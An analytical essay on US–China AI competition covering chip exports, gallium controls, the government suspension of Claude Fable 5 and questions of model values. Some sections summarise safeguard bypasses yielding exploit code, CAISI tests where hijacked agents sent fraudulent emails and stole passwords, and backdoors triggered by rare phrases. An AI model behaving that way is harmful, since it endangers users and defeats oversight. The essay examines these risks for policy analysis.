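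A buyer's dependence on American chips also gives Washington leverage, because it can withhold them later. American officials appear to have combined this reasoning with the argument about Chinese production. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials came to think H200 sales could slow China's push for chip independence, while restrictions on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would preserve the American lead.

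Sacks's argument about diffusion concerns third countries more than China. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, quotes him using it against the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to limit chip exports to many countries, including close partners. Sacks could be right about Poland and wrong about China, because extra compute in China goes directly to a rival of the United States, while extra compute in Poland does little to help one.

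### How far chips tie their buyers

Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy and owns Nvidia shares, replies that AI has "remarkably little lock-in". Users can switch models when a better one appears, and the chips in a data centre do not determine which model runs on them. He also expects AI to make software easier to move between systems.

Chip sales to China helped Chinese models to spread. According to Brookings' *Ball game's over*, DeepSeek's models of early 2025 were suited to the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for China. Chinese companies then rushed to buy the H20. In December 2025 Nvidia advertised a tenfold gain in performance for Moonshot's model Kimi K2 Thinking on its Blackwell servers.

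A developer who has built its software around CUDA may find it hard to leave Nvidia. *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* (2026), Hugging Face's audit of the 4,000 most-downloaded open models on its website, gives some support to this idea. It found that many leading American and Chinese developers had trained at least one model on Nvidia chips. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was the only notable developer recorded as using Huawei's Ascend. But many developers do not disclose their hardware, and those who use Nvidia may simply prefer a faster chip.

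Some Chinese companies have managed without Nvidia. BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (2026) reports that Zhipu opened a one-gigawatt data centre with several clusters of 10,000 chips and no Nvidia products. Inference may be easier to move off Nvidia's chips than training. Chinese officials reportedly wanted companies to use Nvidia's H200s for training and Chinese processors for inference, according to CNA. Companies would then depend on Nvidia's software more for developing models than for serving them to customers.

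### Scarce chips and the buyer's alternatives

Mowshowitz also objects that Americans and their allies could have used the chips sold to China. He argues that Nvidia can sell all it can make, so Western buyers will buy any chips that export rules keep out of China. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, made a similar point in November 2026. She said the new rule on remote access would not reduce the company's revenue because customers were already waiting for its most advanced chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The investment bank Jefferies was less confident and forecast a loss of $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year.

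Even when there is a queue for Nvidia's newest chips, sending older ones to China reduces the supply to American buyers only if the two products compete for the same factory capacity, memory or packaging. To guard against this, the American rule of January 2026 required exporters to show that H200 sales would not reduce the production capacity available to American customers. It also capped shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States. At that limit, China would still receive a third of the chips shipped to the two countries.

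Mowshowitz also doubts that Nvidia's sales to China would deprive Chinese chipmakers of business. He argues that demand for AI chips in China exceeds supply and that Beijing already supports domestic production as much as it dares. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, it loses no customers when Nvidia sells one. Nvidia's sales would hurt Huawei only if customers could choose freely and Huawei had chips left over, or if companies bought Nvidia chips with money that would otherwise have paid for new Chinese factories and designs.

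### The break-even condition

When A sells computing power to B, B's own chipmakers may produce less than they would have without the sale. B's total compute changes by the amount A sells minus the amount B's chipmakers no longer produce. The sale leaves B with less compute only if each unit sold displaces, on average, more than one unit of B's own production.

The sale is less likely to widen A's lead over B if A gives up some of its own compute to make it. If A gives up H units, its lead changes by D − S − H. If A would otherwise have kept every chip it exports, H equals S, and the sale widens A's lead only if D is more than twice S.

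Imported chips take time to displace B's own chip production, but they add to B's compute as soon as they are delivered. The example below assumes that no chips wear out. B buys 30 chips from A in year 1, and its own chip output then grows more slowly because some of its companies now prefer A's chips.

| Year | B's output without the purchase | B's total without the purchase | B's output after the purchase | B's total after the purchase |
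|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 15 | 55 |
| 3 | 40 | 70 | 25 | 80 |
| 4 | 80 | 150 | 40 | 120 |

B has more compute for three years and less in the fourth. If the effect on B's chipmakers were smaller, the crossover would come later or never. Much of the disagreement about chip sales is therefore about timing. Mowshowitz thinks the important race is to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and that it could end soon, so an early gain for China would matter most. Someone who expects decades of ordinary competition could accept a stronger rival for three years in exchange for a weaker one in the fourth.

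### Testing it on the H20 and the H200

American controls introduced in October 2022 kept Nvidia's best AI chips out of China. Nvidia then designed the weaker H20 to stay within the limits. It earned $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024 by selling hundreds of thousands of H20s to Chinese customers, according to Brookings. The US government stopped the sales in April 2025 and promised in July to license them again, according to a Tom's Hardware article that SoylentNews reposted. In August, Trump announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips to China. The Chinese government then told the country's technology companies to stop buying.

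Trump went further in December 2025 and allowed China to buy the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). The January rule replaced a presumption of refusal with a review of each application and imposed a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

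This time the Chinese government held up most of the chips. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says that ten Chinese companies had American approval by May, but that the companies pulled back after guidance from Beijing. In August Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, each received 10,000 chips for use only in Hong Kong, BGR reports. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people cited by CNA, although small quantities had reached the mainland. Nvidia then stopped shipping. Kress gave no reason, but said China had bought $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. In December Huang was still arguing before Congress for sales.

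Revenue of $2.4 billion is hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 chips. A year earlier, an eight-chip server cost about $300,000 in China, or $37,500 per chip including the rest of the machine. At that price, $2.4 billion buys about 64,000 chips, and at half the price about 130,000. Nvidia may have recorded other sales at different times, or customers may not yet have paid for most of the stockpile. The stockpile figure comes from anonymous sources, so it is best treated as an upper estimate of how many chips China could have let in at once.

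Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in Baptista and Pan (2026), *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap*. If each is counted as equal to one H200, which is generous to Huawei, the stockpile equaled slightly more than six months of Huawei's shipments. Letting the stockpile into China would have lowered the country's compute only if Chinese chipmakers had later lost more production than that as a result.

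Another estimate makes the hurdle higher. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that Feith cites, expected Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for American production. If one B300 does the work of two to four H200s, the stockpile was worth 150,000 to 300,000 B300s, or about one to five years of Huawei's output at its 2026 rate.

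Chinese chipmakers did gain customers as Nvidia lost them. Nvidia's shipments in China fell 44 percent in a year, to 678,000, and its market share fell to 34 percent. IDC's growth rates imply that Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025, nearly two thirds of the 1.9 million total. Its shipments then fell by about 530,000 over the year, while other suppliers' rose by about 640,000. These figures do not fit reports, repeated by BGR and the SoylentNews repost, that Nvidia's Chinese share had dropped to nearly zero.

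This is limited evidence for Nvidia's case. Local suppliers more than replaced its lost volume, but IDC counted units, not computing power, and did not specify which Nvidia chips were in its total. China's restrictions on imports and promotion of domestic chips would also have raised Huawei's sales, whatever the US did. China was working towards chip independence long before the 2022 controls, as Sastry and colleagues note, so some of the growth would probably have happened anyway.

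Prices suggest that imported H200s would have displaced few Chinese chips in 2026. H200 servers tripled in price, which would not have happened if Huawei and its Chinese rivals could have met demand at the old price. Chinese factories were selling all they could make, so most imported H200s would have added to China's total compute. The H20's effect is less certain, because Nvidia sold it in large numbers while Huawei was still growing, and nobody can observe how fast Huawei would have grown without that competition.

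Nvidia's chips could more plausibly displace Huawei's by using up Chinese companies' budgets. Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. CNA reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion. If Nvidia delivers them, the companies cannot spend that money on Huawei's chips. Selling weak chips in place of Chinese ones might even meet the break-even condition, since S would be small for each dollar Huawei lost.

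Chinese officials worried that H200s would slow domestic progress, and considered making companies buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with them. Their caution is some evidence that imports can hurt China's chipmakers, but Beijing's control over imports also makes the American plan less likely to work. Beijing can limit imports, reserve inference for domestic chips and attach purchase quotas, so it will try to admit only the chips that add more compute than they displace. A sale would reduce China's compute only if Beijing misjudged its own interest or lost control of its companies' purchases.

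H200 sales on the scale Washington approved therefore seem unable to meet the break-even condition, at least for the next few years. The long-run claim about software remains untested because few of the chips arrived.

### American chips and Chinese models

A seller may keep its share of chips and still lose model users. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Sam Bresnick, Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen, 2026) describes how this happens outside China. American cloud companies fill data centres with American chips and rent capacity to inference providers, which run models for others. Those providers, including the American firms Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks, offer Chinese models to customers around the world. In November 2026, at least 16 providers based outside China offered DeepSeek's latest model, including Amazon's Bedrock.

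China could not easily support that foreign use alone. It does not make enough advanced chips for its own companies, according to Bresnick and his co-authors, and American companies design nearly all the data-centre AI chips in use worldwide. The American share of chips can therefore be near 100 percent even when Chinese models are heavily used, partly because American companies supply the chips those models need. In *China's Token Exports Are Exploding*, published earlier in 2026, Liao made a similar inference from OpenRouter's rankings and thought the processing outside China probably took place on Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

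Sixteen providers offer DeepSeek's model, so it is widely available, but that count doesn't measure how many people use it. It also doesn't prove that American chips made the model popular, since customers may want it for its price. The evidence does show that selling chips is not enough to spread American models, because the same data centre can run Chinese models too.

Chinese developers may also earn money from this use. Moonshot requires companies that serve its open Kimi K3 model and have more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate with it, while smaller hosts can run the model without negotiating. An open-weight licence can therefore bring in revenue from large hosts, even though the developer owns none of the machines.

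When Fireworks runs a DeepSeek model for a customer in Brazil, DeepSeek doesn't need to rent any chips, so the remote-access rule of November 2026 has little effect on such use. Bresnick and his co-authors welcomed the rule as a way to widen the American lead in model quality, but still saw a conflict between exporting chips and wanting the world to choose American models.

### Compute at home and partners abroad

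Exports to friendly countries create a milder form of the same conflict. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a CNAS discussion paper, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) argue that American policy has to balance keeping most of the world's advanced compute in the United States with encouraging other countries to build their AI on American infrastructure. While chips are scarce, exporting them to partners serves the second aim but leaves fewer for the United States.

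How much such agreements reduce the American lead depends on the number of chips involved. If each of the 300,000 chips in the agreement with Qatar were as powerful as a B300, they would amount to about 4 percent of the Institute for Progress' estimate of American production in 2026. Many agreements of that size would reduce the lead more, especially if power shortages in the United States also pushed large training centres abroad.

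Mowshowitz would put more weight on trust. He accepts that the Diffusion Rule treated some allies too strictly, and would relax it for the remaining members of NATO. But he objects to large data centres in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments he considers unreliable and likely to use the chips as leverage. He also cares mostly about selling foreigners American AI products, rather than chips. He thinks the main reason to build elsewhere is that the United States and its closest allies lack power and permits, a problem their governments could do more to fix.

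Gertz and Kilcrease propose limiting China's access, helping other countries buy American technology, and attaching basic safety and security conditions to approvals of AI infrastructure. Such conditions are practical because a chip stays in a known building with a known owner. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the November rule, a foreign data centre that later begins to provide the restricted access needs a licence even for chips it has already installed. A data centre in Nairobi could meet that requirement for every chip it owns and still run mostly Chinese models for its Kenyan customers.

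## What a supplier can do to those who depend on it

A supplier, or a government with authority over one, may be able to do three things to the supplier's customers: withhold the product, observe how they use it, or tamper with it so that it works against them. A data centre in Nairobi that runs a Chinese model on American chips depends on both countries in different ways. The American government can refuse to license the data centre's next chips. Alibaba cannot take back a copy of Qwen that the data centre has already downloaded, but it could have trained the model to misbehave before releasing it.

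In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote about the power to withhold trade. As Akimitsu summarises the argument, a large state steers trade towards smaller partners and then exploits the dependence this creates. The dependence has to be unequal, because a state can't easily threaten to cut off trade if it would lose as much as its partner. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman applied a similar idea to global economic networks. A state with authority over a central point in a network can shut rivals out, which they called the chokepoint effect, and collect information from whatever passes through, which they called the panopticon effect.

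Tampering belongs beside these two powers in AI because models write code, read email and act on a customer's behalf.

### Why a cheap input can stop production

Akimitsu uses a standard result about costs to distinguish expensive inputs from indispensable ones. If a product costs C per unit to make, and each unit uses an amount x of an input with price p, the input's share of the cost is θ = px/C. A 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ percent. If the price rises by a larger fraction r and the maker keeps using the same amount of the input, the new cost is C × (1 + θr).

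Suppose an accelerator costs $10,000 to make and contains $10 worth of a refined metal. If the metal doubles in price, the accelerator costs $10,010 to make, or 0.1 percent more. Even if the metal rises to ten times its original price, the accelerator costs only $10,090. But if memory makes up 30 percent of the original cost, a doubling of its price adds $3,000.

But if the maker cannot get the metal at all, it cannot make the accelerator. Suppose it sells each accelerator for $30,000, at a profit of $20,000. It would pay up to $20,010 for $10 worth of metal rather than stop production. If the supplier refuses to sell the metal for a million accelerators, it loses $10 million in revenue, while the maker loses $20 billion in profit. This is the unequal dependence that Hirschman described, and it is greatest when the input is cheap.

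A cheap input is also cheap to stockpile. Enough metal for two million accelerators would cost $20 million plus storage, and the accelerator maker could pay a new refinery several times the usual price without raising its costs much. Withholding an input therefore stops production only if the customer runs out before finding another source or redesigning the product. Akimitsu cites research by Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat, which found that when natural disasters hit suppliers, their customers also suffered large losses, mainly where the input was specific and hard to replace.

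### China's gallium controls

Gallium resembles the metal in the example. It makes up a negligible share of a chip's cost, and almost all primary production is in China. Gallium has no ore deposits of its own, so producers recover it while refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Other countries could therefore rebuild production, but they would need plants.

On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington announced new controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, China, which already required licences to export gallium, banned its sale to the United States. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites China's Export Control Law. The notice prohibits exports of dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, to American military users or for military purposes. "In principle" it also bars exports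 of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to any American buyer, and it orders stricter checks on who buys graphite and why. Anyone in any country who passes restricted Chinese goods to an American buyer becomes legally liable.

Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025), citing Reuters, reports that the ban caused shortages in the United States and that some companies redirected shipments through other countries, which the liability for third countries was meant to prevent. Akimitsu adds that the price outside China rose sharply. Neither source reports that a chip factory had to stop. The ban therefore shows that China can make gallium scarce for American buyers, but not that it can halt their production.

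China suspended the ban after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a trade truce in South Korea. The suspension began on 9 November 2025 and was due to end on 27 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China suspends part of control measures on dual-use items export to US* (2025). Three days before it ran out, the Commerce Ministry extended it to 27 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The ban on exports to military users stayed in force throughout, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

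Civilian exporters also still need a licence. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), described the extension as a pause in restrictions specific to the United States, not the end of China's export controls. So Beijing can still delay or refuse a shipment while the ban is suspended. Officials also learn which companies are buying, and for what, when they check end users and end uses for a licence.

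The extension lasts only two months, so China can still use the ban as a threat in trade talks. The wider truce expires on 10 January. The day after China announced the extension, Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. China's Commerce Ministry had also threatened countermeasures against the new American rule on using AI chips in foreign data centres. The Straits Times credits China's export controls with helping make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war, but those controls also covered rare earths, so gallium was at most part of the reason.

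China answered restrictions on chips with restrictions on minerals, so a country can use its control of one layer of the AI stack to bargain in a dispute about another. Akimitsu cites a 2026 model by Christopher Clayton and colleagues in which a dominant state combines threats across several economic relationships to win concessions. On that view, a country's share of any single layer is a misleading measure of its leverage.

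### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The effect was much faster when the United States withheld a model in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, it received a government order to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

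The order came from the Commerce Department in an "is informed" letter. Such a letter tells a company that it needs an export licence from that moment, without the usual public consultation, as Lawfare explains. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the letter relied on two powers:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
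- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows the department to require a licence when goods might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither fit well. The order applied to foreigners from every country, not only those on the military-intelligence list. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Mayer Brown points out that a bill then before Congress would have given the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it lacked that authority.

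Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is also sceptical. A Fable user receives an answer but not the model's weights (its trained parameters), which are the technology itself. The government could reply that foreign developers can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. But the export rules' ban on releasing technology to foreigners within the United States exempts compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from them. Lawfare was more favourable to the government and called the legal framework at least "facially plausible".

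No court settled the question. Legion, a California company that makes AI tools for lawyers, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after the government lifted the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 2026). Members of Congress had asked about the order in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). In July the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

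The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and reported that all of them could write the same exploit. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that finding, but if the finding is right, foreign attackers could have found most of what the order denied them elsewhere.

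On 26 June the government let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, and had offered officials expanded early access to future models and their safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Control over access therefore gave the government influence over the developer as well as its customers.

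### Sudden loss and slow replacement

The damage to customers is harder to measure. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports that Legion employed Canadians who worked from Canada, and that it claimed in its complaint that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Fable had been available for only three days, so few companies can have come to rely on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. The companies most exposed were those whose software switched automatically to the newest model. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that they could lose service even if all their staff were American.

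AI Central claims that American companies' use of Chinese models surged during the suspension, but it gives no separate figure for those 18 days. Some customers may have switched because of Fable, but American companies on OpenRouter had begun moving to cheaper Chinese models months earlier.

A manufacturer that loses its gallium supplier can use its stocks for a while, but a customer cut off from a closed model has none, because the developer's machines produce each answer on request. Gallium takes much longer to replace, though, since a new refinery can take years, while many customers of a closed model can switch to another the same afternoon. A bank would recover more slowly if it had spent a year testing one model and needed a regulator's approval for any replacement. Fable's suspension showed only how fast a government can withdraw a model, not how long customers take to recover.

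### The powers compared across the stack

What a supplier can do depends largely on whether the product stays under its control after the sale.

| Layer | Withholding | Observation | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Can stop future shipments, but not take back stocks | Export licences reveal buyers and uses | Difficult, because buyers can test purity |
| Chips | Can stop future chips, spare parts and software updates | Limited if the customer runs the chips itself | Possible in design, manufacture or software updates |
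| Cloud | Can close an account at once | Operator sees how much customers use, and may be able to see their data | Possible through the systems it operates |
| Closed model | Can cut off access at once | Developer or host can read requests and answers | Can change the model without the customer's consent |
| Open-weight model | Can withhold later versions only | None for the developer if someone else runs the model | Possible before release or in a new version |

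The same chip can give its supplier more or less power depending on who operates it. If a Qatari company owns its accelerators, the American government can refuse it new ones, but the old ones keep running. If the company rents them from an American cloud provider, the provider can end its access the same day. Owning chips at home therefore protects a country from sudden loss better than renting a larger number from a foreign company.

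A customer might fear that a chip contains a hidden function that sends out data or shuts the chip down. Such a function would be hard to find, because an accelerator has billions of transistors that most buyers can't inspect. But the customer can limit the damage by controlling what the servers containing the chip connect to. A cloud customer has less protection, because the provider also runs the network.

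### Open weights and later versions

The developer of an open-weight model can change the licence for future versions or sue someone who breaks the existing one, but nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

A developer can, however, stop publishing the weights of later versions, which leaves its users with an ageing model and no official fixes for its faults. This may not matter for years to someone who uses the model to translate leases, but it may matter within months to a software company whose rivals use much better coding models. Withholding new versions therefore takes time to have an effect, and it mainly affects customers who need models close to the best available.

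The essay *Did The Race Stop Being About Intelligence?* cites a July 2026 Reuters report that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including open-weight ones. The officials had made no decision and set no timetable. Chinese developers have kept releasing models since then. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and scheduled its weights for release by the 27th, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In November providers outside China were offering DeepSeek's newest model, so any limits Beijing may have imposed had not closed off Chinese open-weight models by then.

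A ban would also reduce the influence China gained from publishing the models. Foreign companies choose open weights partly because no one can switch them off, and they would have less reason to build on models whose next version might never be released. According to the essay, China faces a choice between disrupting American rivals with cheap models and keeping control of a strategic asset.

### Who can see the requests

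When a lawyer types a client's secrets into an AI service, whoever runs the model can usually read them. For a closed model, that is the developer or a cloud company that hosts it under licence. Anthropic required customers' data for Fable to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, but a government or a thief might also want the stored requests.

With an open-weight model, the developer and the operator can be different companies. A person who uses DeepSeek's own app sends questions to DeepSeek. If the same person uses a DeepSeek model on Amazon's Bedrock, Amazon's machines process the questions and DeepSeek doesn't receive them. If a hospital runs the model on its own servers, no outside company has to see the data. The model's nationality is the same in all three cases, so a count of tokens by developer is a poor guide to who can observe them.

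The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's office for evaluating AI models, uses this difference in its testing. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese model's weights and ran them on servers it controlled, so its test questions never went to Z.ai. It cautioned that the same model might behave differently through Z.ai's service, especially in security tests.

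Running a model locally keeps the developer from seeing requests as they come in, but it doesn't guarantee secrecy. A model that can browse the web or send email could still pass data to someone outside, either because its developer trained it to or because an attacker tricked it. A hospital can reduce that risk by running the model without an internet connection, though this makes the model less useful.

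### Tampering and the official evaluations

A developer could train a model to write insecure code for certain customers, or to behave differently when its input contains a particular phrase. Outsiders can also interfere with a model built in good faith if its defences are weak. CAISI has published evidence on weak defences, mainly from testing two kinds of attack. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while doing a task.

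In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow hidden malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated workplace, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and stole passwords. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated more of the Chinese government's claims than the American models did.

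Those models are now old, and the results for GLM-5.2 in July 2026 were better. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on each model, and none worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI then used an automated system that kept inventing new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models in the test but not as long as the closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working exploit. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models.

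The difference between the DeepSeek and GLM results suggests that a model's developer and date matter as much as its country. CAISI is not neutral, since it belongs to the department that promotes American AI abroad. When it published the DeepSeek results, Lutnick presented them as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes several findings in the Chinese model's favour, which make the report more credible.

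None of these results is evidence that a Chinese developer tampered with a model. Poor resistance to hijacking is a security fault that any attacker can exploit, and a company rushing to release a model could introduce it by accident. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's capabilities, resistance to attack and safeguards, but did not search for hidden behaviour. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 dealt with the model's hacking ability.

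Hidden behaviour is much harder to find than poor performance. CAISI checked DeepSeek's claims about its V4 model by running benchmarks that DeepSeek had not featured in its report, and the model did worse on some of them. But a model that misbehaves only in response to one rare phrase will pass every test that leaves the phrase out. Reading the weights does not solve the problem, because researchers can't yet translate billions of numbers into a complete account of what a model will do. Testing can lower the risk, but it cannot rule out hidden behaviour in a large model.

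Open weights make the search somewhat easier. Anyone can test the file for as long as they like, and customers can confirm that they are running the same file others tested. The developer of a closed model can change it after it has been tested. But a fault in an open-weight model stays in every copy until each user replaces it, while the developer of a closed model can correct it for everyone at once. People who run open weights can also remove the model's refusals, as CAISI notes, so its safeguards won't stop a determined user.

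### How much market share each power needs

When a supplier withholds a product, the share that matters is the part of supply that customers cannot replace in time. China's 2024 ban on sales to the United States covered both gallium and antimony, but China mines only 36 percent of the world's antimony. American buyers can try to buy from the mines that produce the other 64 percent, while China sells its output to the customers those mines used to supply. They cannot do the same for gallium, because other countries produce only about 1 percent of it. They would have to get Chinese gallium through a third country, which the ban prohibits. The mining figure may understate China's control over antimony, since refining is often more concentrated than mining.

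A smaller supplier can do as much damage if its rivals have no spare capacity. Suppose a company that makes 20 percent of the memory for accelerators stops production while the other memory makers are running at full capacity. Accelerator production would fall by up to a fifth once stocks of memory ran out. The lost memory would be just as hard to replace even if the company's share of total AI spending were tiny, as ASML's is.

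The sudden withdrawal of a closed model does more harm when its developer has a large market share, because many customers need a replacement on the same day. Other developers might have good enough models but too few chips to serve everyone. Cloud companies could rent them the chips left idle by the withdrawal, but this would take some time to arrange. A developer with 2 percent of the market could disappear without causing such a shortage, but its disappearance could still seriously harm a customer that had built its whole product around the developer's model.

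A developer whose service handles a third of a country's requests could learn from them which industries are growing, what companies are planning and what worries people. It needs a share that large to see the whole country, but it could spy on a single weapons maker with only that company's employees as customers. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see requests that other companies process, however large its share of tokens, so the popularity of Chinese models on American hosts is a smaller threat to secrecy than it first appears.

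Popularity matters more for tampering, since a hidden fault in an open-weight model is present in every copy, including those on American servers. A developer that wanted to disrupt a whole economy would need a widely used model, but wide use would also bring more researchers who might find the fault. An attacker with a single target could use a model that few people use or examine. If that model helped one electricity company write its control software, a hidden fault could be enough to cause a blackout.

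## Whether a widely used model spreads its maker's values

People use "value alignment" to mean two things. The first is whose moral and political views a model's answers reflect. An answer that calls Taiwan part of China, for example, reflects the Chinese government's view. The second is whether a model reliably does what its developers and users intend. A model that deletes a customer's files when asked to sort them is misaligned in the second sense, regardless of which political views its answers reflect.

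A model can reliably do what its developer intends and still serve its users badly. If a developer wants its model to avoid discussing the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989 and the model always does so, it is useless to a student who asks about the subject.

When politicians say that popular models spread their makers' values, they usually mean moral and political views. Their argument has four premises:

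1. Developers shape how their models answer contested questions.
2. Those answers change what users believe or do.
3. The effect survives the changes that other companies make when they build products on the model.
4. A model's influence grows with its share of use.

If any of these is false, a larger market share brings a developer or its country little influence over opinion.

### Whose views the models express

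In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tested whether models reflect their developers' views by asking 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how favourable the writer seemed towards the person described. This is closer to ordinary use than asking for a model's opinions in a political questionnaire, since people do ask chatbots about figures such as Edward Snowden.

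The ratings varied with the developer's home region. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did, while the Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. The models differed in language as well as developer, so this comparison overstates the developer's influence.

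Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with equality and sustainability, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty. Among the Chinese models, Baidu's leaned more towards China and Russia, and Alibaba's more towards the United States and Europe. A country's share of model use therefore includes models with different outlooks.

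Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, found a much weaker link between a model's origin and its moral views. They gave two surveys to ten American and ten Chinese models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. The first was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The second was a set of 19 questions from the World Values Survey on whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and corporal punishment are justifiable. They gave each survey to each model 20 times and averaged the answers. They compared these with answers from about 500 people in each country for the first survey and more than 2,300 in each for the second.

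The researchers first rescaled the ratings so that a habit of giving high scores would not affect the result. They then used cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite patterns to 1 for identical ones, to measure how closely a model's pattern of answers matched a person's. Both groups of models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people.

On the World Values Survey, the models' similarity to Chinese participants was 0.30 lower on average than their similarity to Americans. The gap was about 0.285 for Chinese models and 0.315 for American ones, a difference of only 0.03. On the moral foundations survey, the gap was about 0.175, and the model's country of origin made no significant difference.

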